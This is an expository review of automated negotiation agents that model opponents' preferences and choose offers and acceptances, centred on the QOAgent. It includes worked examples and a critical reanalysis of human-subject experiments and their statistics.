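### Counting values and guessing from past offers

*Frequency models* use counts instead of hypotheses. They assume that people ask for their preferred values more often and concede less on the issues that matter most to them. For example, HardHeaded, the agent that won the 2011 International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, counted how often each value appeared in the counterpart's offers. Whenever an issue's value changed from one offer to the next, the agent reduced that issue's estimated weight.

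Counting is fast and needs no list of types, but it can mislead. Imagine a job candidate who makes three offers that differ only in salary and hours:

| Offer | Monthly salary | Working day |
|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | 9 hours |
| Second | $12,000 | 8 hours |
| Third | $12,000 | 9 hours |

The salary changed once and the hours twice, so counting changes correctly suggests that this candidate cares more about salary. But $12,000 and nine hours each appear twice, while $20,000 and eight hours each appear once, so counting how often each value appears would suggest that the candidate prefers less money and a longer day.

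A similar error occurs when a person keeps sending the same offer. Counting then overestimates how much the person wants the values in that offer, and may score values that have not appeared as worthless. Scientist, a later agent, reduces these errors by comparing groups of offers instead of consecutive pairs, and by changing its estimates less as the talks go on. Keskin and colleagues note that it still does not account for how much utility the counterpart gives up between offers.

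Despite these faults, frequency models were the most effective of the existing methods in talks between programs, according to an earlier comparison that Keskin and colleagues cite. The competition agent described in *ChargingBoul* (2025) still uses a frequency model to estimate what each bid is worth to the other side.

Catholijn Jonker and colleagues developed another method, the *guessing heuristic*, which assumes that the counterpart's utility function is linear and predicts their preferences from their past offers. The user enters their preferences at the start, and the agent then does all the bargaining. According to Lin and Kraus, Jonker's group tested the method in negotiations between a buyer and a seller. As buyers, agents bargaining with other agents usually did better than people bargaining with other people.

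Jonker and colleagues then had people play the buyer against an agent. The people scored somewhat higher than agents had in the same role, and the group believed this was because they had forced the agent to concede more than they did. The trial measured scores, not how accurately the agent inferred the buyers' preferences, so the agent may have inferred them well and still conceded too much.

### Comparing offers for conflicts

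Keskin and colleagues designed *conflict-based modeling* for negotiations with people, which seldom run beyond 20 to 30 offers. Like Hindriks and Tykhonov, they assume that utility is additive and that the counterpart concedes over time. But their agent uses only the order of the offers, so it needs no assumption about how fast the person concedes. It compares every pair of offers, assumes the person prefers the earlier one, and corrects its estimate of the person's preferences when a comparison contradicts that estimate.

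The candidate's first and third offers differ only in salary, so the agent infers from their order that the candidate prefers $20,000 to $12,000. The second and third differ only in hours, so it infers that the candidate prefers eight hours to nine. The candidate offered the higher salary with the longer day before the lower salary with the shorter day, so salary must matter more than hours. All three conclusions are correct, whereas the simple count gave a wrong result from the same offers.

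The method depends on the order of the offers. If, to seem friendly, the candidate had opened with $12,000 and nine hours and then asked for $20,000, the agent would have concluded that the candidate preferred $12,000. When comparisons conflict, the agent keeps the ordering that more of them support. A few odd moves therefore do little harm in a long exchange but may decide the result in a short one.

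The agent also needs an initial ordering of the counterpart's preferences. Keskin and colleagues let it start with an arbitrary order or the reverse of its own. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a similar fallback for a language-model negotiator, which asks about its partner's preferences early on and, if the answer is unclear, assumes that they are opposite to its own. Once it has an order, conflict-based modeling spaces the values of each issue evenly. It scores three salaries at one third, two thirds and 1, whatever the real gaps between them. It can therefore learn that someone prefers $20,000 to $12,000, but it has no direct evidence of how strongly.

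Keskin and colleagues tested the method on records of negotiations between people and agents. In one study, set on an imaginary desert island, 42 people each divided eight survival items with an agent over about 15 rounds on average. In the other, 28 people each divided four kinds of fruit with an agent over about 19 rounds. Each person negotiated twice, for a total of 140 sessions. The researchers fed the recorded offers to three models and compared each model's final estimate with the person's score sheet.

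They used two measures. The *Spearman correlation* compares the estimated ranking of all possible deals with the true one and equals 1 if they match exactly. The *root-mean-square error* measures how far the estimated utilities are from the true ones. Conflict-based modeling did significantly better than HardHeaded's and Scientist's frequency models on both measures in both studies. The paper plots these results without stating the averages, but it does give figures for a separate test against 15 automated agents. The Spearman correlations were:

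| Domain | Possible deals | Conflict-based | Scientist | HardHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 240 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Energy grid | 625 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Party | 3,072 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Politics | 23,040 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Supermarket | 49,392 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The method's lead is large in some domains and absent in others. Its root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keskin and colleagues write that it had the lowest error in every domain, but in their figures HardHeaded had a lower error in the politics domain (0.16 against 0.20), as did Scientist in the supermarket domain (0.18 against 0.21).

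The human studies are more relevant to an agent that will face people, but the researchers applied the models to talks that had already taken place. The studies therefore show that conflict-based modeling infers people's preferences from their bids more accurately, but not that an agent using it would get better deals from them. The two domains were also small, with 256 possible deals each.

No later comparison using people's bids appears to have replaced this one. The most detailed recent accuracy figures come from language models negotiating with each other. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), a negotiator identified its partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimate of the worst deal the partner would accept was off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, enough to misjudge whether any deal was possible. Its stated confidence in the top priority was almost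 the same when it was right (0.537 on average) as when it was wrong (0.520). Taking part in a negotiation gave no advantage over reading the transcript of someone else's.

### What offers reveal without saying so

A person who keeps the apples and offers the bananas probably values the apples more. Negotiation researchers call such evidence from offers *implicit* information, as opposed to explicit statements such as "I like apples more than bananas". Offers can mislead, however, because they may also reflect what the person thinks the other side wants.

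Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, tested implicit information exchange in both directions. In the study, 232 people in the United States negotiated a job offer with an agent that played the employer. They had seven minutes to agree on salary, bonuses, stock options and vacation, each with ten levels. Salary mattered most to both sides. The person cared more about bonuses than vacation, and the agent had the opposite preference, so both could gain by trading one for the other.

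Some participants faced an agent that learned only from what they said. It weighted each issue by the number of positive statements they made about it minus the number of negative ones. Others faced an agent that also used their offers. For each issue, it divided the levels a person claimed by the levels they left to the agent, then averaged the result with the weight from their statements. For example, claiming eight levels of salary and leaving two gives salary an offer weight of 4, while an even split of vacation levels gives vacation a weight of 1. If two issues tied, the agent assumed that the person's ranking of them matched its own.

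Johnson and Gratch also varied the agent's own offers. Each time, the agent looked for efficient deals that would give it about 60% of the total value. One version chose the deal that revealed the least about its priorities, with similar levels on every issue. The other chose the deal that revealed the most, conceding heavily on what it valued least and very little on salary.

The agent ranked people's priorities significantly more accurately when it used both their offers and their statements than when it used their statements alone. Earlier research had found the same in records of completed talks between people, and this experiment showed it also holds while an agent is bargaining.

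People were apparently worse at using the same kind of evidence. Johnson and Gratch report that participants judged the agent's priorities less accurately when its offers revealed them, and conclude that the offers confused the participants. One of the statistics reported for this result must be wrong, because an F statistic of 1.458 is far too small to produce a p-value of 0.002. Participants also rated both the statements and the offers of the more revealing agent as less realistic, which fits the idea that they were confused.

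Even so, the revealing offers led to better deals. The two sides' combined score averaged 106.2 points, compared with 102.26 when the agent hid its priorities, and the participants' own average rose from 36.25 to 40.79. They could benefit from the bonuses the agent gave up without understanding why it did so. But among people whose agent learned only from statements, those who received revealing offers were less satisfied with the outcome, rating it 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.65 for those who did not. Johnson and Gratch suggest that an agent should say what it has inferred, for example by asking someone who keeps conceding vacation days whether those days matter little to them.

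The agent's more accurate reading of people's preferences had no overall effect on joint points. It helped when the agent's own offers revealed little, and weak evidence suggested that it hurt when they revealed a lot. Johnson and Gratch cite a meta-analysis of automated agents that similarly found that better opponent models did little to improve outcomes, while the strategy for generating offers made a much larger difference. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Models that had been told their partner's preferences often had an accurate picture of them well before the talks ended, but they still bargained mainly by anchoring and making small adjustments, and seldom looked for trades across issues.

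## Choosing an offer and deciding whether to accept one

Once the QOAgent has identified the most likely type of counterpart, it must choose a deal to propose and decide whether to accept the counterpart's proposals. The counterpart would probably reject the deal that is best for the agent, so Lin and colleagues used *qualitative decision theory*, a set of methods for choosing when probabilities or exact utilities are unavailable.

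### The offer rule

The rule combines Luce numbers, which the agent also uses for learning, with ranks. To find a deal's *rank* for one party, the agent sorts all possible deals from that party's worst to its best and divides the deal's position by the number of deals. The best of four deals has rank 1 and the worst has rank 0.25. The agent then calculates two numbers for every deal:

a = own rank × own Luce number

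b = (counterpart's Luce number + own Luce number) × counterpart's rank

For each possible deal, the agent takes the smaller of two numbers, then proposes the deal for which that number is largest. Lin and colleagues describe this procedure in words in *GPNEG*, and Bonardi's slides give the formula.

The number a measures how good the deal is for the agent, and b estimates how acceptable it looks to the counterpart. The agent's Luce number appears in b because Lin and colleagues assume the counterpart also considers whether the agent would accept. Bonardi interprets the sum of the two Luce numbers as a rough measure of the deal's total benefit to both parties.

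Taking the minimum is a pessimistic way to estimate whether a deal will be accepted, because it assumes the chances depend on whichever side likes the deal less. An average would let one side's enthusiasm make up for the other's reluctance, even though either side can reject the deal.

Suppose there are only four possible deals, and each party's utilities add up to 20:

| Deal | Own utility | Counterpart's utility | a | b | Smaller number |
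|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 8 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The second deal has a Luce number of 6/20 = 0.3 for the agent and 4/20 = 0.2 for the counterpart. Its ranks are 0.75 and 0.5, respectively. So a is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 and b is (0.2 + 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.25. The agent proposes this deal. The first deal is worth more to the agent, but it is the counterpart's worst, so its b is only 0.125.

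The rule favors the agent more than the word "pessimistic" suggests. If b left out the agent's own Luce number, the second and third deals would tie at 0.1, so including it tips the choice towards the agent. Also, b can be the smaller number only for deals that the counterpart ranks lower than the agent does. For all other deals, the rule uses the agent's own score.

The QOAgent takes its minimum over the two parties and uses only the counterpart type it considers most likely, so it is not pessimistic about its own beliefs. This differs from the *maximin* criterion in decision theory, which usually means considering every state the world might be in and choosing the action whose worst result is best. Applied to an unknown counterpart, that criterion would mean checking how each possible type would receive an offer.

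### The acceptance rule

When an offer arrives, the agent works out what it would propose next and compares the two deals. Lin and colleagues give these steps:

1. If the offer is worth at least as much to the agent as its own next proposal, it accepts.
2. Otherwise, it estimates what each of the two deals is worth to the counterpart. If the values differ by no more than a threshold T, it rejects the offer and makes its own proposal, because the counterpart would hardly notice the difference.
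3. If they differ by more than T, it accepts with a probability equal to the offer's rank in its own ordering. If it does not accept, it makes its own proposal.

Suppose the counterpart proposes the third deal in the example. The agent would get 4 points from it, compared with 6 from its own proposal. The counterpart would lose 2 points by switching to the agent's proposal, so if T is below 2, the agent goes to the last step and accepts with probability 0.5. It would accept the fourth deal with probability 0.25 and the first with certainty.

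If the threshold T is very large, the agent never accepts an offer worse than its own next proposal, while if T is close to zero, it decides at random whether to accept almost every such offer.

Step 2 uses the size of the difference regardless of its direction, which can also lead the agent to accept a worse deal. For example, a person might carelessly propose a deal worth 3 points to each side when the agent is about to propose one worth 6 to each. With T at 2, the gap of 3 points sends the agent to the last step, where it may accept the person's deal, even though the person would have been glad to get the better one. The agent would avoid this mistake if it checked whether its own proposal was better or worse for the person.

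Bonardi's slides reverse the last step, so that the agent *rejects* with a probability equal to the rank. The version in *GPNEG* makes more sense, because under the reversed rule the agent would accept the fourth deal in the table 75% of the time and the third only 50%, even though the third is worth twice as much to it. The worked example in the slides does not show this problem, because its offer has a rank of 0.5 and both versions accept it half the time.

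The slides also add a *reservation price*, a minimum utility below which the agent will not accept an offer. The steps in *GPNEG* include no such minimum, but one would be useful in the tobacco domain, where England's status quo starts near the middle of its range of scores. If the deals were spread evenly over that range, one worth slightly less than the status quo would have a rank of about 0.49. An agent playing England could then accept it almost half the time, although England would be better off with no deal.

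Lin and colleagues use ranks so that the agent judges offers by their relative rather than absolute value. This makes acceptance less sensitive to the scale of the scores, but it discards information about the gaps between deals. If four deals are worth 100, 99, 98 and 1 point, the third has a rank of 0.5 even though it is worth almost as much as the best.

However, people find it easier to rank outcomes than to give them utilities, according to *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024), which studies negotiation based on rankings alone. The QOAgent could not work this way, because it needs scores for its Luce numbers and for T.

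### Accepting at random

Lin and Kraus say that building randomness into an agent makes it harder to manipulate and more flexible about accepting agreements and ending the talks. The group kept the idea, since Kraus describes both the QOAgent and the KBAgent as non-deterministic.

The argument about manipulation is only partly convincing. If an agent always accepts offers above a fixed limit, a counterpart can start low and raise the offer until it finds that limit. Random acceptance hides the limit, but it also lets a counterpart succeed by repeating a poor offer. If the agent makes a fresh random choice each time someone proposes a deal with a rank of 0.25, it has a 76% chance of accepting within five attempts. The Bar-Ilan protocol does not limit messages, so a counterpart can make these attempts quickly.

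Randomizing can also lower the agent's average score when the counterpart does not respond to it. Suppose the agent can accept the third deal for 4 points or hold out for the second, which is worth 6. If it holds out, it gets the second deal with probability p and nothing otherwise. Holding out is therefore worth 6p on average, so the agent should accept if p is below two thirds and hold out if it is above. At p = 0.9, accepting is worth 4 points, holding out averages 5.4, and choosing by coin toss averages 4.7. A random choice can never beat the better option on average here. It can only protect an agent that does not know which option is better, or one whose counterpart would exploit a predictable choice.

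### Expected utility

The standard alternative to the offer rule is to maximize expected utility. If p(o) is the chance that the counterpart accepts deal o, u(o) is its value to the agent and v is the value of continuing after a rejection, the agent proposes the deal with the highest

EU(o) = p(o) × u(o) + (1 − p(o)) × v

Suppose the counterpart would accept the four deals in the example with probabilities of 5%, 30%, 80% and 95%. If rejection leaves the agent with nothing, the expected utilities are 0.4, 1.8, 3.2 and 1.9, so the agent should propose the third deal. If rejection is worth 3 points, the expected utilities become 3.25, 3.9, 3.8 and 2.05, and the agent should propose the second deal, because a better fallback makes it worth risking rejection to ask for more.

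The QOAgent's offer formula has no term for v, so it does not account for how much worse a failed summit would be for Zimbabwe than for England.

The argument for the QOAgent's rule is that nobody can give the agent reliable values of p(o), and maximizing expected utility can lead to very bad choices when the probabilities are wrong. If the agent used the counterpart's Luce numbers as acceptance probabilities and set v to zero, the second and third deals would tie at 1.2, whereas the third is clearly better under the sharper probabilities above. But the QOAgent still needs a model of the counterpart, because it uses that person's utilities to calculate b, and assuming the wrong type can distort its choice too.

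Researchers have since built agents that rely much more on prediction. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025) describes one that keeps updating its model of the opponent during play and searches for a strong response to it. People negotiated with this agent in Deal-or-No-Deal, a family of two-player bargaining games. An approach like this can account for what may happen after a rejection, which the QOAgent's formula leaves out.

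### Concession over time

A time-based strategy sets a target utility that falls as the deadline approaches. One common form is

target(t) = u_min + (u_max − u_min) × (1 − t^(1/e))

where t is the fraction of the time that has passed, and u_max and u_min are the agent's opening demand and its lowest acceptable value. The number e sets the pace. Negotiation researchers call a strategy with e below 1 *Boulware*, because it holds out until late, and one with e above 1 *Conceder*, because it gives ground early. In the four-deal example, with a maximum of 8 and a minimum of 2, a Boulware agent with e = 0.2 still demands about 7.8 points at the halfway mark, so it proposes the first deal. A Conceder agent with e = 2 has dropped to about 3.8 and could propose the third.

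This method needs no model of the other party, and it makes the concessions that people expected from the fishing-dispute agent but did not get. Lin and Kraus suggest that concessions may also make a person more comfortable accepting a deal or conceding in return.

It is difficult to choose how fast an agent should concede. Lin and Kraus describe AutONA, an agent that Byde and colleagues built to negotiate prices and quantities using a concession mechanism. At first, it did worse than people. After its designers adjusted several settings, its results came closer to people's but were no better. The designers concluded that other environments would probably need different settings.

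The QOAgent's formula has no schedule of concessions that would make its proposals steadily more generous. In the four-deal example, subtracting one point from every score, as a cost of delay might, leaves the second deal ranked first. The proposal can change if the agent revises its belief about the counterpart's type, or if the cost of time alters the Luce numbers enough. The agent's proposals did vary in the logs that Rosenfeld and Kraus studied.

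Much of the agent's flexibility therefore comes from its acceptance rule. In the example, it can accept the third deal without ever proposing it. According to Bonardi's slides, most of the agreements the agent reached were based on offers people had made, so the acceptance rule may have influenced its results more than the offer rule did.

### Acceptance and the deadline

The first acceptance step, taking any offer at least as good as one's next proposal, is a standard rule in automated negotiation. In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) found that it was the most common rule in the sample of agents they surveyed, and they tested it against alternatives. To test each rule, they added it to three of the best bidding strategies from a 2010 competition and ran them against all seven competitors. The opponents could not accept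 offers, so differences in the results depended on the rule under test. Each rule went through 2,520 negotiations in four domains, including the tobacco domain. Utilities ranged from 0 to 1, and failing to agree was worth 0.

| Acceptance rule | Agreements | Average utility of agreements | Average utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| Worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
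| Anything after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Own next offer, plus a late rule | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The overall average is the share of talks that end in agreement multiplied by the average utility of those agreements. Under a demanding rule, the deals are excellent but most talks end without one, while accepting anything near the deadline secures a deal of lower utility. The best rule in the table used the standard test and, in the last 2% of the time, also accepted any offer better than every other offer from a recent period as long as the time remaining.

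Baarslag and colleagues explain that the standard test relies on the bidding strategy to concede before time runs out. The QOAgent's bidding formula does not guarantee this. The agent's random step can save some deals, but the chance of accepting does not rise as the deadline approaches. Suppose an agent playing Zimbabwe receives an offer worth 0 points in the final period. If the deals are spread evenly over Zimbabwe's range, that offer has a rank of about 0.45. An agent that reached the random step would reject it 55% of the time, even though the status quo is more than 600 points worse and there may be no time for another offer.

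The late rule would not transfer directly to negotiations with people. The programs in these tests could exchange many bids in a three-minute session. In a 28-minute negotiation with a person who makes about four offers, the last 2% lasts 34 seconds, and the 34 seconds before it will often contain no offers. An agent that bargains with people could instead weigh a late offer against the status quo and its estimate of the chance that one more proposal would succeed.

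### Properties from bargaining theory

Lin and colleagues write that their offer rule, though unconventional, conforms to some properties from classical negotiation theory that mediators mainly use. The formula has one important property of this kind. If one deal is better than another for both parties, its rank and Luce number are higher for both, so both a and b are higher. Apart from ties, the agent therefore always proposes a Pareto-efficient deal if it has the counterpart's utilities right. If it assumes the wrong type, its proposal may be inefficient for the real person.

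The rule lacks other properties that the mathematician John Nash required of a bargaining solution. One is symmetry, meaning that the result should not depend on which party is which. In the four-deal example, the agent proposes the second deal, but a counterpart using the same rule would propose the third. This asymmetry is reasonable for an agent that represents one side, but a mediator would need a more neutral rule.

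Another of Nash's conditions is that adding or removing deals that nobody would choose should not change the result. Adding four deals that are worth nothing to either party leaves the Luce numbers in the example the same, but it raises the counterpart's rank for the first deal from 0.25 to 0.625, because four deals are now worse than it. The first deal's smaller number becomes 0.3125, and the second deal's becomes 0.2625. The agent now demands its favorite deal, although neither side's opinion of any of the original deals has changed.

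Real domains may contain many possible deals that are bad for both sides. These would raise the ranks of all the serious proposals and weaken the part of the formula that restrains the agent. A designer could reduce the effect by removing deals that both sides would reject before calculating the ranks.

### Domains with many deals

Lin and Kraus also warn that the QOAgent "does not scale well when numerous offers are proposed", and that its performance can then deteriorate. The offer rule is one likely cause, because it scores and ranks every possible deal for both parties. This is easy with the 1,296 deals in the job domain, but fifteen issues with five values each would give about 30 billion deals. Some other agents of the period could not handle the largest competition domains, so Baarslag and colleagues left those domains out of their tests.

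Additive utility makes the total needed for a Luce number easier to calculate. The agent can find the average utility from the separate tables for each issue, then multiply it by the number of deals. It could estimate ranks from a random sample of deals, and a sample of 10,000 would usually put a rank within about one percentage point of its true value. Finding the best proposal is harder because the agent cannot choose the best value for each issue separately. Ranks depend on the whole deal, and the minimum depends on both parties.

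## The QOAgent against people: agreements and scores

Lin and colleagues ran 88 simulations with computer science undergraduates at Bar-Ilan, 44 in each domain. Each student negotiated once with another student and once with the QOAgent, without knowing in advance which was which. Half met the person first and half the agent, so that practice would not favor either.

Each negotiation between people involved two students, so each domain produced 22 of these and 44 negotiations with the agent, which played each role 22 times. The researchers can therefore compare the agent's scores as England with those of students in the same role. This is fairer than comparing the agent's score with its counterpart's, because players can earn more in some roles than in others.

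### Scores in the same role

The average scores below cover every talk, including those that failed. The average ranks cover the agreements.

| Role | Agent's score | Person's score | Difference | Agent's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 565.1 | 331.8 | 233.3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Zimbabwe | 18.45 | −92.6 | 111.05 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Candidate | 409.0 | 309.7 | 99.3 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
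| Employer | 437.3 | 410.6 | 26.7 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The agent's average score was higher than people's in all four roles, but only its leads as England and as the candidate were statistically significant. Lin and colleagues used a t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance. Recalculating from their published averages and standard deviations gives the same t values they reported, 3.10 for England and 2.76 for the candidate. If the agent and the students were equally good, gaps this large would appear about 0.4% and 0.9% of the time. Both results would still be significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for testing four roles. For Zimbabwe and the employer, the same calculation gives 13% and 46%, so chance could easily explain those leads.

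The group's papers describe this result differently. *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents* (Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues, 2006) reports a test in a single domain, with a significant advantage on one side and none on the other. The abstract of *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information* states that the agent got significantly better agreements "in most of the cases". It did so in two cases out of four, by the figures above. Kraus's later survey lists the agent as significantly better than people in one role.

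The students set a low standard as England. Those who played England against other students averaged 331.8 points, hardly more than the roughly 318 a player would get by agreeing to nothing for all 14 periods. The agent's 565.1 is a large improvement but still well short of 895, the top of England's range.

### The score of the person opposite

An agent can raise its own score by finding better trades or by taking more from its counterpart. Lin and colleagues hoped for better trades, and one of their goals was to see whether the agent would increase social welfare, by which they meant better scores for both parties.

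| Person's role | Score against a person | Score against the agent | Joint score, two people | Joint score with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | −92.6 | −322.55 | 239.2 | 242.5 |
| England | 331.8 | 311.5 | 239.2 | 330.0 |
| Employer | 410.6 | 448.82 | 720.3 | 852.8 |
| Candidate | 309.7 | 342.45 | 720.3 | 779.7 |

When the agent played England, it scored 233 points more than a human in that role, while the person playing Zimbabwe scored 230 fewer than against a human opponent. The joint score rose by only about three points, so nearly all of the agent's advantage came from the other side's loss. Lin and colleagues do not test whether Zimbabwe's loss is statistically significant, but their averages and standard deviations give a t of 2.97 (p ≈ 0.005). The evidence for that loss is therefore about as strong as the evidence for the agent's gain.

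Some of that loss could come from delay or from talks that failed. A Zimbabwe player who reached the deadline without a deal would score about −834 points, and one extra failure in 22 talks would lower the average by more than 30. But the agreements were also worse for Zimbabwe. Their average rank fell from 0.60 to 0.41, which delay can't explain, because a fixed charge per period doesn't change how a player ranks the deals. The students who signed these agreements still did far better than they would have with no deal, which helps to explain why they signed.

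Lin and colleagues point instead to the sum of the two sides' ranks, which rose from 1.17 to 1.25 when the agent played England, a significant increase. But only England gained, with its rank rising by 0.24 while Zimbabwe's fell by 0.19.

The agent was a better partner when it played Zimbabwe. It scored 111 points more than students had in that role, and the person playing England scored only 20 fewer, so the joint score rose by about 90 points. Neither the agent's gain nor the person's loss was statistically significant.

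In the job domain, people playing the employer averaged 38 points more against the agent than against a student, and people playing the candidate averaged 33 more. Neither gain is statistically significant, but the joint score rose significantly, from 720.3 to 852.8, when the agent played the candidate.

The printed figures for that joint score contain two errors. The agent's 409 points and the employer's 448.82 add up to 857.8, not 852.8. The employer's average was probably 443.8, because the reported t value of 2.48 fits a joint score of 852.8 and the agent's 409 fits the separate test of its own score. Lin and colleagues also report t(22) = 2.48 with p < 0.002, but with 22 talks in each group, a t of 2.48 corresponds to a p of about 0.017, and no usual version of the test lowers it to 0.002. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the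 printed p value suggests.

The structure of the two domains may partly explain the contrast between them. The two countries' interests clash over the fund and the aid, so a negotiator who does well on those issues leaves the other worse off. The job domain seems to have given the agent more room to improve the result for both sides, since when students bargained with each other, both sides did worse, on average, than the agent and the people it bargained with.

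### Full agreements

In the tobacco domain, 64% of the talks between people ended in a full agreement, compared with more than 72% of the talks with the agent. In the job domain, the shares were 72% and 86%. Lin and colleagues conclude that a person is significantly more likely to reach a full agreement with the agent than with another person (p < 0.006 for both domains).

Their test does not support that conclusion. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a table of counts would be if its rows and columns were unrelated. The rows were the type of partner (a person or the agent), and the columns were the outcome (full, partial or no agreement). A small p-value from such a table means that the outcomes differed in some way between the two types of partner, but the difference may be entirely between partial agreement and no agreement.

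The percentages can be turned back into counts:

| Domain | Full agreements, two people | Full agreements, person and agent | p for full agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 14 of 22 | 32 of 44 | 0.57 |
| Job | 16 of 22 | 38 of 44 | 0.19 |

The last column gives the result of Fisher's test comparing full agreements with all other outcomes. Neither difference is close to significant. Two more full agreements among the student pairs would have closed the gap in the tobacco domain, and three more would have closed it in the job domain. When the domains are pooled, 30 of 44 student pairs reached full agreement, compared with 70 of 88 pairs that included the QOAgent, and the difference is still not significant.

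The three-column test could give a much smaller value even with the same shares of full agreements. If all eight of the incomplete tobacco talks between students had ended without any deal, and all 12 of the incomplete talks with the agent had ended in partial deals, the result would be highly significant. It would be just as significant if the students had all the partial deals and the agent had all the failures. The p-value therefore does not show whether the agent's incomplete talks ended better or worse than the students'.

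The agent may well help people reach full agreements, since the share of full agreements was higher in both domains. But 22 talks between people per domain are too few to be sure.

All of these tests, including the recalculated ones, also assume that the talks were independent, which they were not, because the same students bargained with the agent and with each other. If they kept their roles, the 22 people who faced the agent's England were the same 22 who faced a student's England. A comparison within each person would have accounted for this overlap and might have produced stronger or weaker results than the published tests.

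### Explaining the one-role result

Lin and colleagues were puzzled that the agent was significantly better in only one role per domain. They noted that EQH had shown the same pattern in the fishing dispute.

There may be little difference between the roles to explain. A significant result for England and a non-significant one for Zimbabwe do not show that the agent's advantage differed between them. The 95% confidence interval for its lead as Zimbabwe runs from about −32 to 255 points, which includes its 233-point lead as England. In a rough test, the two leads do not differ significantly, and the same is true in the job domain. If the agent's true lead as Zimbabwe was the 111 points observed, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. An agent with a moderate advantage in both roles will therefore often reach significance in just one. The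 group's next agent, the KBAgent, did significantly better than people in both roles.

If the roles do differ, Lin and colleagues' most developed explanation is leverage. England gains from delay and can put pressure on a counterpart who loses by it. The fishing dispute fits this explanation because Spain also gains from delay. In the job domain, the candidate doesn't gain from delay, so Lin and colleagues have to rely on their psychological argument that the candidate will be hired anyway.

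A student playing England has the same leverage as the agent playing England. Leverage can explain why England does better than Zimbabwe, but it can explain why the agent does better than a student in the same role only if the agent used it more fully. The students' average of 331.8 is close to what England gets for doing nothing, which suggests that they left much of their leverage unused.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that the agent accepts agreements more readily than people do, and they offer this as a reason for its higher average as Zimbabwe, which saves 16 points for every period cut from the talks. But ending the talks early would hurt England, which gives up 12 points for every period cut. The explanation therefore best fits the agent's lead as Zimbabwe, which may have been due to chance, and poorly fits its lead as England, which was the largest.

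A related explanation, that the agent gives more weight to the cost of time, is limited because the agent's rules leave little room for time to matter. People can lose sight of a small charge as it builds up, but the charge has little effect on the agent's choices either. It is fixed, so it falls equally on all deals signed in the same period. It can affect the choice between accepting an offer now and making a proposal for the next period, but only by 16 points for Zimbabwe or 12 for England, on scales that run to about 1,500 points.

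Lin and colleagues had the impression that people in the job domain judged offers more by their content than by their points, and this explanation fits the results there best. It may have mattered when people played the candidate. The agent did equally well in both roles, with average ranks of 0.75 as the candidate and 0.77 as the employer. The students matched it as employers, at 0.75, but averaged only 0.56 as candidates. The agent's significant lead in this domain therefore came from human candidates' poor scores, not from unusually good play by the agent as the candidate.

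Computer science undergraduates will soon be looking for jobs, so those who played the candidate may have asked for the contract they would have liked themselves, whatever its score. Those who played the employer had no such wishes to distract them. This is a guess that the averages cannot confirm, but if it is right, the agent outscored people partly because some of them were not fully trying to maximize their points.

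The tobacco domain shows the opposite pattern. The agent did much better as England, with a rank of 0.82, than as Zimbabwe, with 0.64, while the students' ranks were almost the same in both roles, at 0.58 and 0.60. No single explanation is likely to cover both domains, and the leverage explanation seems more useful for the tobacco talks than for the job interview.

### Talks between agents

According to Bonardi's slides on the 2008 paper, the QOAgent also negotiated with a copy of itself and with an agent that played the Bayesian equilibrium strategy. Talks between the two copies produced higher individual and joint scores, and better kinds of agreement, than talks involving people. Against the equilibrium agent, the QOAgent also scored higher than it did against people, and the talks ended early. The slides give no figures for these results.

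Two copies of the agent predictably do well together, because each is one of the types on the other's list and chooses its offers by the same rule. Their success is weak evidence of how the agent would do against unfamiliar opponents. *PieArena* (2026), a ranking of language-model negotiators, accordingly lists results for mirror play separately from those for cross-play between different agents.

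Writing after these runs, Lin and Kraus still saw it as a limitation that nobody had shown whether the QOAgent could keep its high scores against other automated agents. They considered this important because an agent in an open market may meet programs as well as people. Unlike a copy of the QOAgent, an opponent built by someone else might, for example, be designed to repeat a poor offer until the random step in the QOAgent's acceptance rule let it through.

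### The students and the setting

All 88 simulations used students of one subject at one university. The gap between the Maryland and Bar-Ilan students in the fishing experiments gives some reason to think that the choice of participants matters. The QOAgent's lead might have been smaller if Lin and colleagues had compared it with experienced negotiators, and larger if they had compared it with people who cared less about points, even if the agent bargained no better.

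In the same paper, Lin and colleagues observe that the pressure tactics common in Britain would probably backfire with a Greek negotiator, and they propose to represent such cultural differences by giving the agent additional types of counterpart. But a type in their model is a set of preferences, and a new score function would not capture how two people who want the same contract can react differently to pressure. The experiments did not test the proposal, since all the subjects came from the same university and the three types differed in their goals.

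The students in the experiments also did not know when they were bargaining with a program, whereas people in many real uses would know. Lin and Kraus cite work by Grossklags and Schmidt on a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Prices there reached the efficient level when the human traders knew that computer agents were taking part. In the brain-scanner study, people accepted low offers from a computer more often than from a person. Together, these results suggest that disclosure changes how people bargain. It might help the QOAgent if people resent its demands less, or hurt it if they try to outwit it.

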